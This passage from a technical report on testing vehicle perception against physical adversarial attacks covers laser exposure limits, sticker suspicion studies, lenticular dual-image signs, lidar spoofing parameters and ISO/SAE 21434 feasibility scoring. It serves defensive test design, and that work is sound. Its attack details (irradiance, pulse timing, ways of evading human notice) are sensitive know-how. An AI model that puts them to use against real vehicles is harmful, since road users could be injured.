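The maximum permissible exposure (MPE) applies where a person stands, not to the product. For exposures to visible light of between about 20 microseconds and 10 seconds, it is 18·t^0.75 joules per square metre, where t is the exposure in seconds. This averages about 25 W/m² over 0.25 s. The 5 mW pointer in the example above exceeds that limit at 10 m but not beyond about 14 m. At 905 nm, the limit for exposures of 10 s or more is about 26 W/m². Pulsed lasers must also meet a limit for each pulse.

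These limits are attractive as a ceiling for the attack budget. They are already expressed as irradiances and have an agreed method of measurement, so different laboratories can apply the same limit. A test site has to protect its staff anyway, and many countries restrict the sale of powerful laser pointers. A vehicle that fails below the MPE has a serious weakness, because an attacker could exploit it with a beam that is safe to look at.

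But an attacker doesn't have to follow any such limit. The 2025 road tests used off-the-shelf components, and people the laser might reach wore protective goggles, so the MPE was not an absolute limit even at the test site. The MPE also depends on the eye's sensitivity, which differs from the sensor's. At 1,550 nm, the MPE rises to about 1,000 W/m² for long exposures because the front of the eye absorbs the light before it reaches the retina. A silicon camera doesn't respond to that wavelength.

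Lidar manufacturers must meet eye-safety limits. Sato and colleagues point out in both studies that this makes it hard to use a more complex fingerprint. Doubling the number of pulses would double the average laser power, and weakening the pulses to compensate would shorten the lidar's range. Capping the attack budget at the maximum permissible exposure (MPE) would therefore restrict the attacker with a limit that in reality applies only to the defender.

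The maximum permissible exposure (MPE) works better as a safety rule for running the test than as the attack budget. Whole-vehicle tests near unprotected people should stay below it. If the attack budget exceeds the MPE, the tester can measure the sensor in a closed enclosure, or clear the track and use goggles. The test report should give the irradiance as a multiple of the MPE so readers can tell which failures require a hazardous beam.

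### Limits for light aimed at a sensor

| Threat parameter | How to state it | What published tests used |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiance at the aperture | Average and peak, in W/m² | Sources of 2 W for cameras and 80 W peak for lidar |
| Wavelength | Range in nanometres, including the lidar's own | Visible light; mostly 905 nm for lidar |
| Pulse timing | Pulse rate, duty cycle and largest timing error | 120 pulses a second for HDR cameras; 1 to 24 million for lidar; errors of about 1 to 2 ns for false points |
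| Aiming duration | Longest unbroken time on the aperture, in seconds | Over 10 s when stationary; about 4 s from 70 m at 60 km/h |
| Emitter position | Distance, height and angle from the sensor's axis | 2 to 8 m for HDR cameras; up to 110 m for lidar |

The tester should measure irradiance with a detector at the sensor's position. Pulsed light requires measuring the peak as well as the average, because a beam that is on for 1% of the time has a peak 100 times its average, and a false lidar pulse has to be stronger than the real echo.

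Testers can calculate how long the beam must stay on target from the car's speed and the distance it travels during the attack. To hide a pedestrian from a car approaching at 60 km/h, from 70 m away to 37 m away, the beam has to stay on the lidar for about two seconds. Testers should also try shorter exposures, since a false object may cause hard braking after only a few scans.

The requirement must also define a pass for cases where the vehicle detects the attack. Sato and colleagues expect software to easily recognise the cloud of random points that masking leaves, and they suggest slowing down as one response. A vehicle that can no longer detect a pedestrian can still avoid a collision if it detects the interference and stops in time, but the same reaction lets an attacker halt traffic at will. The requirement should therefore limit both the vehicle's stopping distance and how often it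 may stop for interference alone.

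## Attacks that people see but do not find suspicious

People can't see infrared light on a sign, but they can see stickers, posters and projections in visible light. How long these stay in place depends on whether people find them suspicious, so many researchers design attacks to look like graffiti, dirt or advertising. A requirement could limit how suspicious an attack may look, as well as its area or brightness, but only if testers can measure suspicion.

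### Four possible reactions

An attack can be invisible, visible but unnoticed, noticed but taken as harmless, or recognised as tampering.

*IAP* (2025) reports a strict test of whether people can see a faint patch. The researchers showed 28 people with a machine-learning background pairs of pictures, one original and one altered, and asked which was altered. They identified the new patch in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for an older method. The test used digital pictures, so it doesn't show that a printed patch would be both invisible and effective.

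*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that people can see but mostly don't notice. Sunlight passes through two slots in a canopy and makes two bright stripes in the canopy's shadow on the road, which lane-keeping software mistakes for lane markings. The attack in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) uses a traffic cone with an altered shape. Drivers are meant to notice cones, but they take this one for an ordinary cone. Both attacks differ from putting a bag over a stop sign, which is obvious tampering.

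Some attacks can be turned on and off. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), the attacker paints a sign with ink that stays invisible until ultraviolet light makes it glow. An inspector might find nothing in the morning on a sign where a driver sees coloured marks that evening. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that their pedestrians in patterned T-shirts can end the attack at any moment by moving apart. A test of whether people find an attack suspicious therefore has to show it to them while it is working.

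### Classes of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they may present to the system. The table lists their five classes, with examples from vehicle perception.

| Class | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input so that no person can tell | Infrared light on a sign |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Stickers that leave "STOP" readable |
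| Non-suspicious input | Create any input that looks real to a person | The altered traffic cone |
| Content-constrained input | Create any input with the required content | A poster that has to show a certain logo |
| Unconstrained input | Create any input at all | A bag over the sign |

Whether an attack counts as non-suspicious depends on who is watching. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of banned people trying to get past face-recognition cameras while guards look on. The attackers' disguises must look like real, mostly uncovered faces. If nobody is watching, they can wear anything, and the attack becomes unconstrained.

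Testers can also check whether a sticker preserves a sign's content more easily than whether the sign looks suspicious. To check content, they can ask people which sign they see and mark the answers right or wrong, but there is no right answer to whether a sign looks suspicious.

### Whose suspicion counts

A driver has about two seconds to look at a sign while also watching traffic. Suspicion helps only if the driver is supervising the system and takes over in time, which can't happen in a driverless car. A passenger may look for longer but usually can't do much about a misread sign.

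A pedestrian can stop 2 m from a sign, where a sticker looks 15 times as wide as it does from 30 m, and can report the sticker. A road-maintenance inspector knows what the sign should look like and can remove the sticker, but may not come for months. Removing it protects every car that follows, not just one car on one approach, as a driver's suspicion does.

These people may also see different parts of an attack. The shadow attack's outdoor test used a 12.5 m long canopy, which a pedestrian could hardly miss. The researchers say their claim of stealth covers only how the stripes look to drivers.

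A requirement for driver assistance could therefore reasonably be based on the driver's view of the attack. For driverless vehicles, the relevant view is that of people who might report or remove it.

### Signs that show two different images

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, made signs that can show one image to a driver and another to a camera. They used lenticular printing, as in postcards that change when tilted. The printer cuts two images into narrow strips and alternates them under a sheet of long, thin lenses. Each strip is half as wide as a lens, so each lens covers one strip from each image and directs them towards different angles.

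With the lenses they used, the two viewing directions must differ by 12.5° to 25°. They fixed three such signs to an indoor surface and photographed them from 1.9 m away at three camera heights, giving viewing angles of 8°, 25° and 33°. One sign showed "Speed limit 60" at 8° and "No passing" at 25° and 33°. The classifier classified every sign as the one visible from that angle.

The set-up doesn't work when the observer is the car's own driver. If the camera is half a metre from the driver's eyes, their viewing angles to a sign 26 m away differ by only 1.1°. The difference reaches 12.5° only when the car is about 2.3 m from the sign. At the distances that matter for braking, the driver and the camera would see the same image.

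The same lenses could still show pedestrians the correct speed limit while showing a car a different one. If the strips run vertically, the image depends on the horizontal viewing angle. At braking distance, a car is usually less than 10° off a roadside sign's axis, while a pedestrian close to the sign may be 30° or more off it.

This attack is hard to cover with any limit based on appearance, because the sheet covers the whole sign, its colour depends on where the tester stands, and neither of the images it shows looks suspicious. The classifier correctly identifies the image it receives, so training it on altered images doesn't help. The requirement has to define the right answer as the sign that the road authority installed, and a viewing test has to include the position of everyone whose suspicion counts.

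### What studies with people have found

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks. The papers on 20 of them claimed that the attack looked natural or was hard to notice, but 11 of these reported no experiment to support this, and only five tested it with people.

Li and colleagues then ran a larger test of their own, using simulated images of cars rather than signs. They compared five published attacks with unaltered cars and cars with ordinary painted decoration. Varying the background, light, angle and distance produced 2,688 images. They recruited 126 people on a university campus, and each person viewed 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece while a device tracked their gaze. Participants then rated how natural each image looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Unaltered cars averaged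 3.93 and the most natural attack averaged 2.77. People also rated attacks as less natural when their gaze was more focused on the car.

Ma and colleagues asked people whether they saw a real sign in each picture and whether the picture was likely to appear in daily life. They avoided asking whether it looked malicious, because the question might have influenced the answers. The table compares their DiffSign patterns with two older methods.

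| Pattern | Saw a real stop sign | Thought it likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |
| NDD, without the word "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| NDD, with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |

The pattern that looked most ordinary was also the one that most people took for a real stop sign. Among the patterns that people rarely mistook for a stop sign, DiffSign looked the most ordinary, but most participants still thought they were unlikely to see it in daily life.

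Three other studies examined driving more directly. For the shadow attack, 60 people who did not know the study's purpose watched simulated driving videos and reported anything abnormal. They did not report the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. In clear-day videos without stripes, they reported nothing in 86% of trials. The stripes therefore raised the share of clear-day trials with a report only from 14% to 20%.

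*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) used a road patch that looks like dirt and misleads lane-keeping software. In an online study, 100 people decided at several points in a recorded drive whether they would take over the driving. Even with the most visible version of the patch, fewer than 25% would have taken over before the attack began to take effect. With the two fainter versions, fewer than 15% would have taken over at 2.5 to 3 seconds before the attack succeeded, about the same as with a plain patch.

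*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) found the opposite with a different attack. Its 30 participants sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and looked at a picture of a physical patch from earlier work, and 80% would have taken over. The patches and questions differed, so the gap between 25% and 80% doesn't measure the effect of study design alone.

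### Do still images predict what drivers notice?

People in a rating study usually know that something may be wrong with the picture, and they have no other task. Gilmer and colleagues point out that noticing a change depends on how much time people have and how motivated they are to find it. Drivers have less time and less motivation, so ratings of still images probably overestimate how often drivers notice an attack on a single pass. Even the videos of the shadow attack showed a car moving at only 8 to 10 km/h on a road without traffic.

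If people don't notice a pattern while looking for problems, a busy driver probably won't either. The 105 drivers in the traffic cone study found the altered cone no more suspicious than a normal one and less suspicious than some broken ones, which is good evidence that it wouldn't alarm a driver. But a low naturalness rating is weak evidence that drivers would notice a pattern, and even weaker evidence that they would act, because a person can find a car's paintwork odd without suspecting an attack.

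Showing people an attack only once also doesn't measure the effect of seeing it repeatedly. If a commuter has a 2% chance of noticing a sticker on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance of noticing it within 50 passes is 64%.

Still images are unreliable even for ranking attacks. Li and colleagues found that one attack, UPC, looked more natural than another, AdvCam, on average, but less natural at 10 m and from some angles. Changing the viewing conditions alone raised ratings by up to 35%. A panel should therefore judge each pattern at several distances and angles. It should also judge clean signs to measure how often people raise false alarms.

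Software is not yet a good substitute for the panel. The best existing image measure that Li and colleagues tested had a rank correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. A network trained on the ratings reached 0.75 on simulated images but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs.

### The case for a suspicion parameter

The area and contrast of a change don't predict how people will react to it. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, 100 people looked at generated stop signs with one feature removed. 19% recognised a stop sign without the word "STOP", compared with 28% without the usual colour and 35% without the usual shape. The detector recognised 82% of the signs without the word but 62% of those without the shape. An attacker can therefore change large parts of a sign without changing what people read, or change a small part and make the sign unrecognisable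 to most people.

Opponents can reply that including such attacks doesn't require a parameter for suspicion. A requirement that limits only area already covers every pattern within that area, suspicious or not, and a limit on colour difference can admit faint posters that cover the whole sign. This reply is stronger for attacks that hide a real sign than for attacks that create a false one, because testing the latter already requires people's judgement to exclude genuine signs. Even then, testers can ask people whether the poster is a real sign instead of whether it looks suspicious.

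The other argument for the parameter concerns how long an attack stays in place. Ji and colleagues argue that attackers have to put stickers up in advance, so the stickers must go unnoticed for a long time. A sticker that stays up for a month can affect many more cars than one that someone removes the next day. Opponents can answer that a single car running a stop sign could kill someone, so tests should also include short-lived attacks.

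### The case against

A test limited to attacks that people don't find suspicious can exclude crude attacks that work. D'Urso and colleagues found that plain black or white squares sometimes lowered a detector's score more than optimised patterns did. If a panel finds a black square suspicious, a vehicle could pass without being tested against one. Supporters of the limit could add a separate test with plain patches, but they would have to set the patches' maximum area without the panel's help.

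Suspicion also depends on place and time. Graffiti on a sign may look normal in a city centre but strange in a village, and people's judgements may change after news reports about attacks on cars. Supporters can reply that a requirement already has to specify the scene, and that testers can standardise the questions, pictures and selection of participants, as they do when they measure image quality. Standardising these makes the result more repeatable, but it doesn't make a panel from one city representative of people in another.

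A more serious problem is that an optimiser may try thousands of patterns, too many for a panel to rate. The tester would have to limit the optimiser to a type of pattern that people are likely to accept, such as copies of real graffiti, and ask the panel to rate only the finished designs. The search would then miss any harmless-looking pattern outside that type.

### Three designs

Suppose a tester has three candidate attacks on a stop sign. One is a black square covering 8% of the face, another is a set of graffiti-like stickers with the same total area, and the third is a faint poster over the whole sign. People can still read the sign in all three cases. The panel and reporting figures below are invented to show how the designs differ.

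The requirement has no suspicion parameter. It limits area to 10% and allows any pattern, so the tester has to include the square and the stickers, but not the poster. The test needs no panel, and another laboratory can apply the same limit with a ruler.

A timed viewing test can set the threshold. A fixed panel of drivers watches two-second clips filmed from a driver's position at road speed. Some clips show clean signs or signs with ordinary dirt. The requirement covers any attack that at most 20% of the panel reports as tampering. If 60% report the square, 15% the stickers and 5% the poster, the tester has to include the stickers and the poster but not the square. If the requirement also keeps the 10% area limit, only the stickers remain.

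With a small panel, many results near the threshold would depend on chance. If 10 of 50 people report a pattern, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 11% to 33%. A panel of 400 would narrow the interval to about 4 percentage points either way.

**Expected time before removal.** This design keeps all three attacks in the test but tolerates fewer failures for those that last longer. Automotive risk ratings already have a related factor, the attacker's window of opportunity. If N people pass the sign each day, each reports it with probability q, and the road authority takes R days to respond, the expected time in place is

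T = 1/(qN) + R.

The table assumes 2,000 passers-by a day, a response time of two days, and 100 cars a day that use the function under test.

| Attack | Reports per 10,000 passers-by | Expected time in place | Cars exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black square | 100 | 2.05 days | 205 |
| Graffiti-like stickers | 4 | 3.25 days | 325 |
| Faint poster | 1 | 7 days | 700 |

People report the square 100 times as often as the poster, but only 3.4 times as many cars are exposed to the poster, because most of the square's time in place is the time the authority takes to respond. With these figures, suspicion is a poor reason to exempt the square from testing.

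If the requirement allows an average of one failure before removal, the vehicle may fail in at most one approach in 205 with the square and one in 700 with the poster. To show this with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 615 approaches without a failure for the square and 2,100 for the poster, which is practical only in simulation.

The weakness of this design is that none of these studies measured its inputs, which are how often people report altered signs and how long the signs stay up. Road authorities may have maintenance records that would help. The formula also doesn't fit attacks that the attacker can switch off, such as projections, fluorescent ink or the patterned T-shirts. For those, the requirement should directly limit the number of exposures and how long each one lasts.

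On present evidence, the best choice for hiding attacks is to keep the physical limits and include every attack within them, however suspicious it looks. A panel could still add attacks that exceed the area limit but look harmless, such as the faint poster. The tester would then include all three attacks, and the panel would judge only a few finished designs. An unreliable panel could make the test harder than necessary, but it couldn't remove the black square from it.

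## From ISO/SAE 21434 attack-feasibility ratings to test limits

Limits on area, light and duration need values, and carmakers already have a procedure for deciding which attackers to design against. The industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, rates how easily someone could carry out an attack, from very low to high. If each rating corresponded to a certain lamp power or search time, the limits in a test requirement could come from the risk analysis.

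### Threat analysis for a stop sign

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) applies to electrical and electronic systems within road vehicles. These include the camera that records a road sign but not the sign itself, so analysts can treat an altered sign as a threat to the camera's output.

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, set out the steps of the analysis. Analysts first identify an asset, such as the correct detection of stop signs. They describe the damage that could result if an attacker compromises it, such as a collision with crossing traffic, and rate that damage from negligible to severe. They then list the attack paths, such as printing a pattern and sticking it on a sign, and rate the feasibility of each. If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the highest rating. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer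 decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the standard's example matrix:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The simplest considers only the attacker's route to the target, rating network access high, adjacent access medium, local access low and physical access very low. Stickers on signs fit this scale badly because analysts could reasonably classify the same attack differently. One might call it physical, since the attacker has to walk up to the sign, and give a severe threat a risk value of 2. Another might call it adjacent, since the attacker never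 touches the car, and give the same threat a 4.

Another method uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use mainly for software flaws. The formula multiplies 8.22 by factors for the attack's route, its complexity, the privileges it requires and user interaction. Breier and Hou calculate that an attack needing physical access can score at most 0.91, so its feasibility is always rated very low, the rating for scores up to 1.05. Only the attack-potential method considers in any detail what the attacker needs.

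### Scores and bands

Attack potential is the effort an attack demands. Analysts choose a level for each of five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Specialist expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
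| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Breier and Hou agree with Unger and colleagues on all these values. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, give 10 points instead of 17 for up to six months, and five bands instead of four. These figures come from the EVITA research project's older model, which they point out does not comply with the standard. An attack that takes an expert three months with specialised equipment scores 27 (very low feasibility) with the standard's values, but would score 20 (low) with 10 points for time.

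*PSP Framework* (2023) criticises the weights as fixed and therefore potentially misleading. But the table is an example in an informative annex, so a manufacturer may use other values. The drawback is that "medium" may then mean different things at different companies.

### What each factor corresponds to in a test

| Factor | Threat parameters or test conditions |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Emitter power, wavelength and timing accuracy; print resolution, colours and material |
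| Window of opportunity | Minutes at the sign, seconds of aiming, and the light and traffic the attack needs |
| Knowledge of the item | White-box or black-box access; knowledge of a lidar's scan pattern |
| Elapsed time | Optimisation steps, queries to the model and trial prints |
| Expertise | Choice of attack method |

Equipment is the easiest factor to translate into a test limit, because a tester can buy a lamp and measure its irradiance at the sign. Expertise has no physical equivalent, but the tester can represent it by choosing the attack method. A layman copies a published pattern, a proficient attacker runs published code, and an expert adapts the attack to the vehicle's defences.

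Elapsed time limits the search only if the tester also knows how the attacker gets feedback. An attacker who has to learn from a car's display, and needs five minutes for each drive past a trial print, can make 96 attempts in an eight-hour day. An attacker with a copy of the model that processes 100 images a second can make 2.9 million in the same day. Both score 0 for elapsed time, so the requirement should limit the number of queries.

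The window of opportunity covers both access and time. HEAVENS, another risk model that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, separates the means of access from the time the target is exposed. This separation suits attacks on perception, where the attacker can usually reach the roadside easily but may have only seconds to aim at a passing car. The window also includes how long a sticker stays up before someone finds it suspicious.

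The attack-feasibility factors do not limit a sticker's area. Covering half a sign takes hardly more paper, skill or time than covering a twentieth of it, so both stickers get the same score. The area limit therefore has to come from another source, such as a requirement that the vehicle still recognise a sign partly covered by a plain patch of up to a given size.

### Three attacks, rated twice

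Breier and Hou distinguish the first attacker, who has to develop a method, from a follower, who repeats a published one. The scores below are illustrative judgements that apply this distinction to three attacks. Breier and Hou caution that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility.

| Attack and attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
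| Printed sticker, first | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Printed sticker, follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Infrared lamp with film, first | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 21 | Low |
| Infrared lamp with film, follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | High |
| Lidar spoofing, first | 17 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 36 | Very low |
| Lidar spoofing, follower | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 18 | Medium |

The first attacker to develop a printed sticker spends up to a month optimising patterns on a public substitute model and trying them out. This takes an expert but no confidential information. An ordinary printer is enough to make the sticker, and applying it takes minutes. Later attackers only have to print the finished pattern, although it may not work on another car.

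If the first attacker needs the vehicle's own model, the knowledge rating rises to confidential and the sum rises to 18, which makes the feasibility rating medium. White-box access makes the attack more likely to work but lowers its feasibility rating, because the score measures only effort. A manufacturer that tests only high-feasibility attacks would then choose the black-box test, which is usually weaker.

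In the infrared attack, a lamp shines through a patterned film onto the sign. Knowledge is rated "restricted" because the Bochum researchers' optimiser needed the classifier's output scores, which a car doesn't display. The window of opportunity is rated "moderate" because the lamp has to stand near the sign in fairly dim light. The researchers' equipment cost less than $50, and an analyst who therefore counts it as standard would subtract 4 points, raising the first attacker's feasibility rating from low to medium.

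**Lidar spoofing** is rated here for hiding a pedestrian from a moving car. The first attacker needs specialists in optics, electronics and tracking, and probably months of work. The knowledge rating can stay at public, because the team can buy the same lidar and study it. The equipment counts as bespoke because someone has to build the emitter and aiming system, though the parts may be available off the shelf. A follower still needs an expert to operate it. If the analyst rates the window of opportunity, two seconds of aiming at a passing car, as difficult instead of moderate, the follower's sum rises to 24 and the feasibility rating falls to low.

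### Working backwards from a rating

The forthcoming specification ISO/SAE PAS 8475 introduces *targeted attack feasibility*, the rating an attack should have after the manufacturer adds its protections. Breier and Hou give "low or below" as an example. A test requirement needs a similar limit, the most demanding attack that the vehicle must withstand.

The risk matrix can provide this. According to Breier and Hou, a common policy is to reduce all risks rated 3 or more. Under that policy, the impact determines how many points the test has to cover.

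| Impact | Feasibility ratings to cover | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Low, medium and high | 24 |
| Major | Medium and high | 19 |
| Moderate | High | 13 |

A sum is difficult to convert into parameters because many combinations of factor levels meet the same limit. Of the 1,280 possible combinations across the five factors, 586 add up to 24 or less and 153 to 13 or less.

Take an infrared attack with major impact, so the limit is 19 points. If it requires an expert (6) and a moderate window (4), the other factors can add 9 points. Here are three ways to use 8 of them:

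| Search time | Access to the model | Emitter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (4) | Black-box, public information (0) | Specialised (4) | 18 |
| One week (1) | Black-box, public information (0) | Bespoke (7) | 18 |
| One week (1) | White-box, confidential (7) | Standard (0) | 18 |

All three attacks have medium feasibility, but they require different tests. Taking the maximum from each column would combine a month's search, white-box access and a bespoke emitter. An attack that needs all of these scores 28, which is very low feasibility and outside what the requirement was meant to cover. A vehicle that withstands it should also withstand the original three, but a failure wouldn't show whether any of those three could succeed. The requirement should therefore list combinations of limits, not a separate maximum for each factor.

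The list can leave out some combinations. Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage without requiring a higher level on any factor. The dominating path then takes priority in testing.

Putting a bag over a stop sign needs no more time, skill or equipment than applying an optimised sticker. If the car drives through the junction in both cases, the bag attack dominates the sticker attack. Breier and Hou call dominance *remediable* if the manufacturer can add a control that stops the easier attack. A map of stop signs might stop the bag attack, but it could also stop the sticker attack. If the manufacturer can't prevent the easier attack, the sticker adds little to the risk unless its consequences differ, for example because human drivers can still read the sign.

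#### From levels to physical units

Each level also needs a physical value, because a word like "specialised" is too broad to set a test limit. An analyst could apply it to both the $3,200 and $44,000 projectors whose reach Lovisotto and colleagues calculated, since both are commercial products. If their beams spread at the same angle, the more expensive one would deliver about three times as much light from the same position. The manufacturer could keep a dated catalogue that specifies, for example, that "specialised" covers infrared lamps up to a certain irradiance at the sign.

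The catalogue would need regular updates because equipment gets cheaper. A new entry would change the test limit even if the vehicle stayed the same, so the requirement should cite a specific edition of the catalogue.

### Criticism of the ratings

Some of the uncertainty comes from the people who assign the scores. Breier and Hou report that Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, found that the standard's attack-potential method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality. Greiner and colleagues singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently, and proposed modified scales.

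Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, replace expert opinion on this factor with a traffic simulation. Their case study estimates the chance that one attacker reaches one target by Bluetooth on different UK motorways. Breier and Hou report that Kamtam, Lu and colleagues also found that the factor doesn't distinguish remote from physical attacks. Simulation would suit attacks that use light well, because the road layout and the car's speed largely determine how many seconds the attacker has to aim.

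Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, also blame subjective assumptions for inconsistent threat analyses. Their software uses language models to build and rate attack trees, which break an attack into steps. The software took about 26 seconds per tree, compared with 36 minutes for human experts. This speed makes it easier to repeat the analysis when a vehicle changes, but the ratings still have no physical units.

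A more basic objection is that effort may not fit on one scale. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) measure the effort of attacking a machine-learning model by attack time, computing resources and number of steps, and measure the damage separately, by loss of accuracy and similar scores. Breier and Hou report that Schröder and Breier concluded that a single value cannot express the effort. A perception test should therefore record search time, computing power and number of queries separately, even if the risk analysis later combines them.

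#### Devising an attack and repeating it

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't separate the effort of devising an attack from the effort of repeating it, although the smart-card industry does so in a set of certification documents called the Joint Interpretation Library. Breier and Hou show how this distinction affects the rating of an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a vehicle computer's check of its own software. The first attacker scores 27, a feasibility rating of very low. Someone repeating the attack scores 11 (high), 15 (medium) or 21 (low) depending on access to the vehicle, so the same technical step can receive any of the four ratings.

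They recommend rating the follower, because vehicles stay in service for well over a decade and published methods remain available. This makes sense for perception too, but it must not reduce the search effort in the test. A follower needs one day because someone else has already found a working pattern. If the tester gets one day and starts from nothing, the test represents neither the follower nor the attacker who found the pattern. The requirement should give the tester either known patterns or enough time to develop new ones.

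#### Robustness that no one has tested

There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because how long an attack takes depends partly on how well the vehicle resists it. If an analyst assumes strong resistance and so rates the attack's feasibility as very low, the manufacturer leaves the attack out of the test and nobody checks the assumption. Breier and Hou describe this problem for attacks on chips and propose not counting any resistance until the required evidence exists.

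They decide what evidence is necessary based on the impact, the attacker's access, and whether a success extends beyond one vehicle or defeats a control that others depend on, rather than on the feasibility rating. A pattern that fools every car with the same software would seem to extend beyond one vehicle, so their rule for hardware would require a test if the impact were major or severe. They have not yet measured whether different analysts reach the same result with this method.

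### An evasion factor

The standard's risk formula also leaves out how often the vehicle detects the attack. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) propose a correction. They simulated a car with lane keeping at 20 km/h. An attacker on the car's internal network falsified the car's measured lane position, using only a statistical model learned from recorded network traffic. The car moved 1.25 m off its intended path, past the 0.9 m limit of its lane, and stayed outside for 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds of the attack. None of the seven monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the samples, compared with a normal false-alarm rate of 1%.

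This attack scores 8 points, so its feasibility is high. A version using confidential design data had almost the same effect but scores 21 points, so its feasibility is low. Much cruder attacks also have high feasibility and severe impact, so they get the same maximum risk value of 5. Yet at least one monitor detected each of them in most samples.

The standard's alternative to the risk matrix is the formula R = 1 + I·F, where I and F are numerical values for impact and feasibility. The proposal adds a factor E:

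R_det = 1 + I·F·E, where E = 1 − the alarm rate of the best monitor.

| Attack | Original risk | E | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from recorded traffic | 5 | 0.98 | 4.91 |
| Using confidential design data | 3 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Signal frozen at one value | 5 | 0.34 | 2.35 |
| Old signal replayed | 5 | 0.21 | 1.83 |
| Signal withheld | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The same idea could apply to perception. Software may easily recognise lidar masking, so E could be low. A sticker may trigger no alarm, which would leave E at 1.

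But the formula treats detection as if it prevented the damage. In the experiment, a monitor detected the withheld signal immediately, yet the car still left its lane for about a second. Under the formula, the adjusted risk is still the lowest possible. A perception test should therefore count an alarm only if the vehicle responds safely and in time. It should also count approaches instead of samples, for the same reason that a per-frame success rate can't predict whether a car will stop.

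The knowledge score also seems to understate what the attacker needs to know. The researchers set the attack to the greatest strength at which two of the monitors stayed at their normal alarm rates. Someone with only public knowledge and recorded traffic would not know that setting. They could choose a weaker attack to avoid detection, but it would move the car less.

### What the regulations require

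UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types. As Yang and colleagues explain, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and a separate approval for each vehicle type. Annex 5 lists threats that the manufacturer's risk assessment must consider. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack vectors in the annex.

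The annex's entries include false satellite-navigation messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. An altered road sign or a laser aimed at a camera arguably fits the second entry. The regulation sets no maximum sticker area, irradiance or success rate, and leaves the manufacturer to assess the risk and choose suitable tests.

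ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, specifically unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. A detector that misreads an altered sign produces an insufficient output, so the specification is relevant to the weakness the attacker exploits. It provides a framework for deriving safety requirements and arguing that a system meets them, but it doesn't provide an attack budget.

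Newer documents don't fill this gap either. SAE J3101-4, from June 2026, concerns attacks that extract secrets from chips or disrupt their calculations. The global rules for automated driving, also from June 2026, are mainly qualitative. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 will let a manufacturer and its suppliers agree on a target such as "low or below", but they will still have to decide how many watts per square metre that means.

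## Repeating a physical attack test and getting the same result

Two tests of the same vehicle can give different results even when the attack limits are set in physical units, such as watts per square metre or square centimetres. The result also depends on the print, the camera, the weather and the random numbers the optimiser starts from.

### Same laboratory, another laboratory, another vehicle

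A test is *repeatable* if the same laboratory gets the same result when it tests the same vehicle again with the same equipment. It is *reproducible* if another laboratory gets that result with its own equipment by following the written procedure. An attack *transfers* if a pattern that fools one vehicle also fools another.

Certification needs repeatability because otherwise a manufacturer can keep retesting a vehicle until it passes. A vehicle with an even chance of passing each time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Certification also needs reproducibility because otherwise manufacturers can take their vehicles to the most lenient laboratory.

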